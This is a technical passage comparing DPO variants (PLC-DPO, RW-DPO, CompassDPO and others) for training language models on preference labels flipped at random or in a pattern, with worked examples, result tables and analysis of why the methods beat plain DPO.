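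If keeping the stated label, reversing it and calling a tie start out equally likely, each gets a third of the weight for a pair at z = 0. In the setting that Cho and colleagues use for their main results, a pair at z = −1 gets 91% of its weight on reversal, 6% on a tie and 2% on the stated label. A confidence rule then sets how much of the ordinary DPO loss to replace. At full strength, about 70% of the loss for the pair at z = −1 would favor the reversed label. The first 7% of training uses plain DPO because early margins carry little information.

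Subtracting the average margin can put most of the weight on reversing a label that the model agrees with, if it agrees less strongly than usual. For example, if the average margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has z = −0.8, and reversal gets 85% of the weight.

When Cho and colleagues removed the option to reverse labels, their method's average win rate against DPO on four sets of prompts fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing the tie option instead lowered it only to 57.6%. Removing the initial phase and the confidence rule lowered it to 48.9%, so the method did slightly worse than plain DPO.

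The tie option is the part of PLC-DPO most relevant to a judge sampled at a higher temperature. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored answers and picked each "winner" at random, much as sampling does when the judge can't separate two answers. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. But the method doesn't recognize ties very reliably. On 10,461 human-labelled pairs, the average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them chose a tie.

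Its ability to find flips depends on where they are. With 20% random flips, the average reversal weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. In another diagnostic, which placed the flips on hard pairs, flipped pairs had lower average weights than untouched pairs at low flip rates, with 0.07 against 0.28 at 5% flips. Flipped pairs had clearly higher weights only at 30%.

### One algorithm, step by step

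Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. The assumed probability of seeing the label is

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

so w plays the part of 1 − εₓ. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 its label is reversed. One label per pair cannot determine w by itself, because the best fit would reverse every label that the model contradicts even slightly. The method, RW-DPO, therefore charges a penalty for lowering w, and the penalty stops growing once w is small enough.

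In the language-model test, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Plain DPO trains the model for the first 43 of 621 updates, which gives the margins some meaning.
2. For each pair in the next batch, the algorithm computes the margin m in favor of the labelled winner. Suppose it is −1, so the model prefers the other answer.
3. It divides m by a robust measure of the spread of the last 2,000 margins. If the spread is 0.5, then z = −2. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the average, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label.
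4. If z is −0.85 or higher, w stays at 1. Otherwise the algorithm computes g = tanh(z/2), which is −0.76 here, and sets

$$w = \frac{\lambda\,(1-g)}{2\,|g|\,(1+\lambda)}$$

5. The penalty strength λ starts at 1.34, so w = 0.66. The algorithm then lowers λ slightly to match the new w and repeats the calculation until w settles, here at 0.64.
6. The model takes a training step on the weighted loss. This pair now pushes the model towards its label with a force of 0.12 instead of the 0.73 it would have in DPO.
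7. The process repeats with the next batch. In the second pass through the data, the algorithm calculates each weight again from the updated model.

With these settings, even the most extreme contradiction leaves w at 0.54. RW-DPO can reverse labels in principle, but in this test it only reduced their influence.

### How flipped labels can beat clean ones

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. All models trained for two passes through the data, and the figures are averages over three runs.

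| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two losses that use a single flip rate behave as the worked example predicts. Smoothing makes the results worse, and robust DPO recovers part of what was lost.

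RW-DPO trained on flipped labels beats DPO trained on clean ones, but the flips almost certainly did not help. RW-DPO already beats DPO by about three points when no labels are flipped, and random flips do not remove that advantage. Its rise from 52.8% to 55.1% with flipped labels is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at the highest flip rate. The result that needs explaining is RW-DPO's advantage on unflipped labels.

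RW-DPO's advantage over DPO on clean labels may come partly from moving further in the same number of steps, because reducing the influence of labels that the model contradicts lets margins grow faster. Plain DPO seems to have needed more training. A second epoch raised its accuracy on held-out pairs from 64.7% to 66.7%, and the one-epoch model won only 37.8% of comparisons with the two-epoch models. Overfitting is therefore a poor explanation, since a second epoch should have hurt DPO if it had started to memorize its data. RW-DPO reached 48.8% after a single epoch, about as good as DPO after two, so a longer run or a different learning rate might give DPO the same benefit.

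The evaluator probably explains another part. Cho and colleagues checked 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs with a Skywork reward model from the same series as the evaluator, and its scores contradicted 22.9% of the labels. PLC-DPO's reversal weight was higher on those pairs, so correcting labels brings training closer to the evaluator's preferences. Many of those labels may actually be wrong, since they also came from an AI judge.

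With 30% flips, however, RW-DPO has lower held-out accuracy than DPO, ranking 61.2% of the unaltered test pairs as labelled compared with 65.3%. Conservative DPO has the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate. Smoothing may keep the order of the answers while limiting how far the model moves, which would explain this combination. The case for RW-DPO in this test depends on trusting the reward model over the dataset's labels.

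PLC-DPO also beat DPO under a different evaluator, but by a smaller margin. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no added label flips, the Skywork reward model put PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO at 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general user requests, and at 76.9% on the 80 Vicuna questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put it at 56.8% on 200 of the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% on the Vicuna questions. The Skywork scores seem to overstate the improvement, but part of it seems real. Luo and colleagues don't report results from a second evaluator for RW-DPO.

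The other datasets in *PLC-DPO* suggest that correcting labels is only part of the benefit:

- On Nectar and ORPO-mix, two collections whose labels are comparatively clean, PLC-DPO won 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons with DPO. After 30% flips it won 72.3% and 69.5% against DPO trained on the same flipped labels. This is what a method that repairs labels should do.
- On HH-Golden, where few labels can be wrong, it won 72.7% without any flips. Here the improvement must come mainly from some other change in how the model trains.

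ROPO did nearly as well as PLC-DPO on the flipped versions of Nectar and ORPO-mix, with win rates of 69.3% and 68.7%. On unflipped Nectar its win rate was only 25.9%, so its filtering can hurt performance when most labels are good.

### Finding the flips may matter less than it seems

Because Luo and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, they could check which ones each method corrected. With 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO reduced the weight of 18% of the pairs. Half of those pairs had flipped labels, but 70% of all flipped pairs kept their full weight. PLC-DPO placed about 10% of its loss on the opposite of the given label, and this share was no higher for flipped pairs than for others. It was measured on the finished model, which may by then have learned some of the flipped labels and stopped contradicting them.

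The two methods had almost identical win rates, even though one was moderately good at finding flipped labels and the other, by this measure, was no better than chance. The success of either therefore can't depend mainly on identifying wrong labels. It may be enough to stop strongly contradicted pairs from dominating the training.

RW-DPO also protects against flipped labels only later in training. After one epoch, flipping 30% of the labels reduced its win rate from 48.8% to 31.6%, a larger drop than DPO's, from 37.8% to 26.4%. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights depend on the policy's margins, which become informative only as the policy improves.

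Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test the idea of limiting influence more directly in *CompassDPO*. After the first 30% of training, their method mixes a reversed loss into the loss for the few pairs in each batch whose labels the model contradicts most. It also pulls the highest 30% of losses in each batch towards a cap. In their ablation, the cap alone helped more than the reversed loss alone.

In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained on about 27,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each labeled with the safer of two answers, after some labels were flipped at random. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 mini, at temperature 0, judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen one. The unsafe rate is how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, as measured by a separate classifier. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and an unsafe rate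 of 73.3%.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe answers, no flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO trained with 30% of labels flipped again beats DPO trained on unflipped labels. But flipping lowers CompassDPO's score by 4.8 points and DPO's by only 2.4, because DPO had improved so little on the untrained model. CompassDPO keeps 76% of its gain over the untrained model, Dr. DPO keeps 74%, and DPO keeps 40%. CompassDPO's advantage over Dr. DPO therefore comes mostly from its higher score with unflipped labels.

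All methods used the same learning rate, and at that rate DPO barely changed the model. With three larger models and no flips, DPO's win rate was between 69% and 76%, and CompassDPO's was between 84% and 90%. The benefit may therefore be smaller elsewhere than the small model's results suggest. Dr. DPO's result was strong here, but in Cho and colleagues' tests on unflipped UltraFeedback, it was no better than DPO. Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which these figures don't measure. With Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO.

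### From artificial flips to real judges

Most of these tests flip labels at random, regardless of the pair. A warm judge's flips fall on pairs it scores as close, where they are hardest to detect. Luo and colleagues calculate the error rate for a learner that knows a pair's true margin d and starts with a 50% prior probability that the label is flipped. Its best guess about whether the label is flipped will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Recovering every flip in a dataset of 20,000 pairs with one label each would require all margins to be around 10 or more.

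In a simulation with known true preferences, RW-DPO found 95% of the flipped labels when flips occurred only at margins of 3.5 or more, and 91% of the labels it flagged were flipped. PLC-DPO found 99%, but only 35% of the labels it flagged were flipped. When flips could occur at margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO found 70%. A judge sampled at a higher temperature produces few of the large-margin flips that these methods find best. Its flips are mostly between responses of similar quality, where a wrong label does less harm, so missing them may matter little in practice.

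Random flips also cancel out, unlike patterned errors. In Luo and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels at random lowered DPO's held-out accuracy by only 1.4 points. In Xu and colleagues' test, flipping the same share based on features of each pair lowered it by 12.8 points. The models and training differed, but the gap is what one would expect if patterned errors teach the model a rule.

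FA-DPO coped with that pattern because its flip model's features captured it. A judge's real preference for long answers would be harder to detect. FA-DPO's features stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the flip model can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that they are unreliable when the *longer* answer won. If a judge always picks the longer answer and is wrong on 30% of pairs, the flip model could at best assign a 30% flip rate to all of them.

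Methods that rely on margins alone can make such an error worse. Suppose the longer answer is the worse one in 100 similar pairs, and the judge picks it in 80 of them. The model learns to prefer longer answers, which contradicts the 20 correct labels. RW-DPO would reduce the influence of those 20 labels, and PLC-DPO might reverse them. Under plain DPO, they would at least limit the margin. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that margins can mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. RW-DPO's guarantees assume that the initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that errors tied to a feature can break this assumption even when they affect a minority of labels.

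In another of their simulations, the true preferences followed a direction in a space of features, and label flips were concentrated on pairs with a particular value of an irrelevant feature. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, DPO's learned direction was off by 34 degrees and RW-DPO's by 32. With the correct labels, the error would have been 9 degrees. RW-DPO had the lowest error of all the methods tested, but it removed less than a tenth of the error the flips added. At a flip rate of 40%, every method was off by nearly 60 degrees.

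These simulations also gave every method an advantage by tuning its settings on correctly labelled validation data. In the language-model test, cDPO and rDPO had a similar advantage because they were given the true flip rate. This advantage was smaller than it appears, since the rate covered only the added flips and not errors in the original labels. A developer with a real judge does not know the flip rate and needs correctly labelled pairs to estimate it. Those pairs could also reveal a repeated error, which no change of loss can detect from the judge's labels alone.
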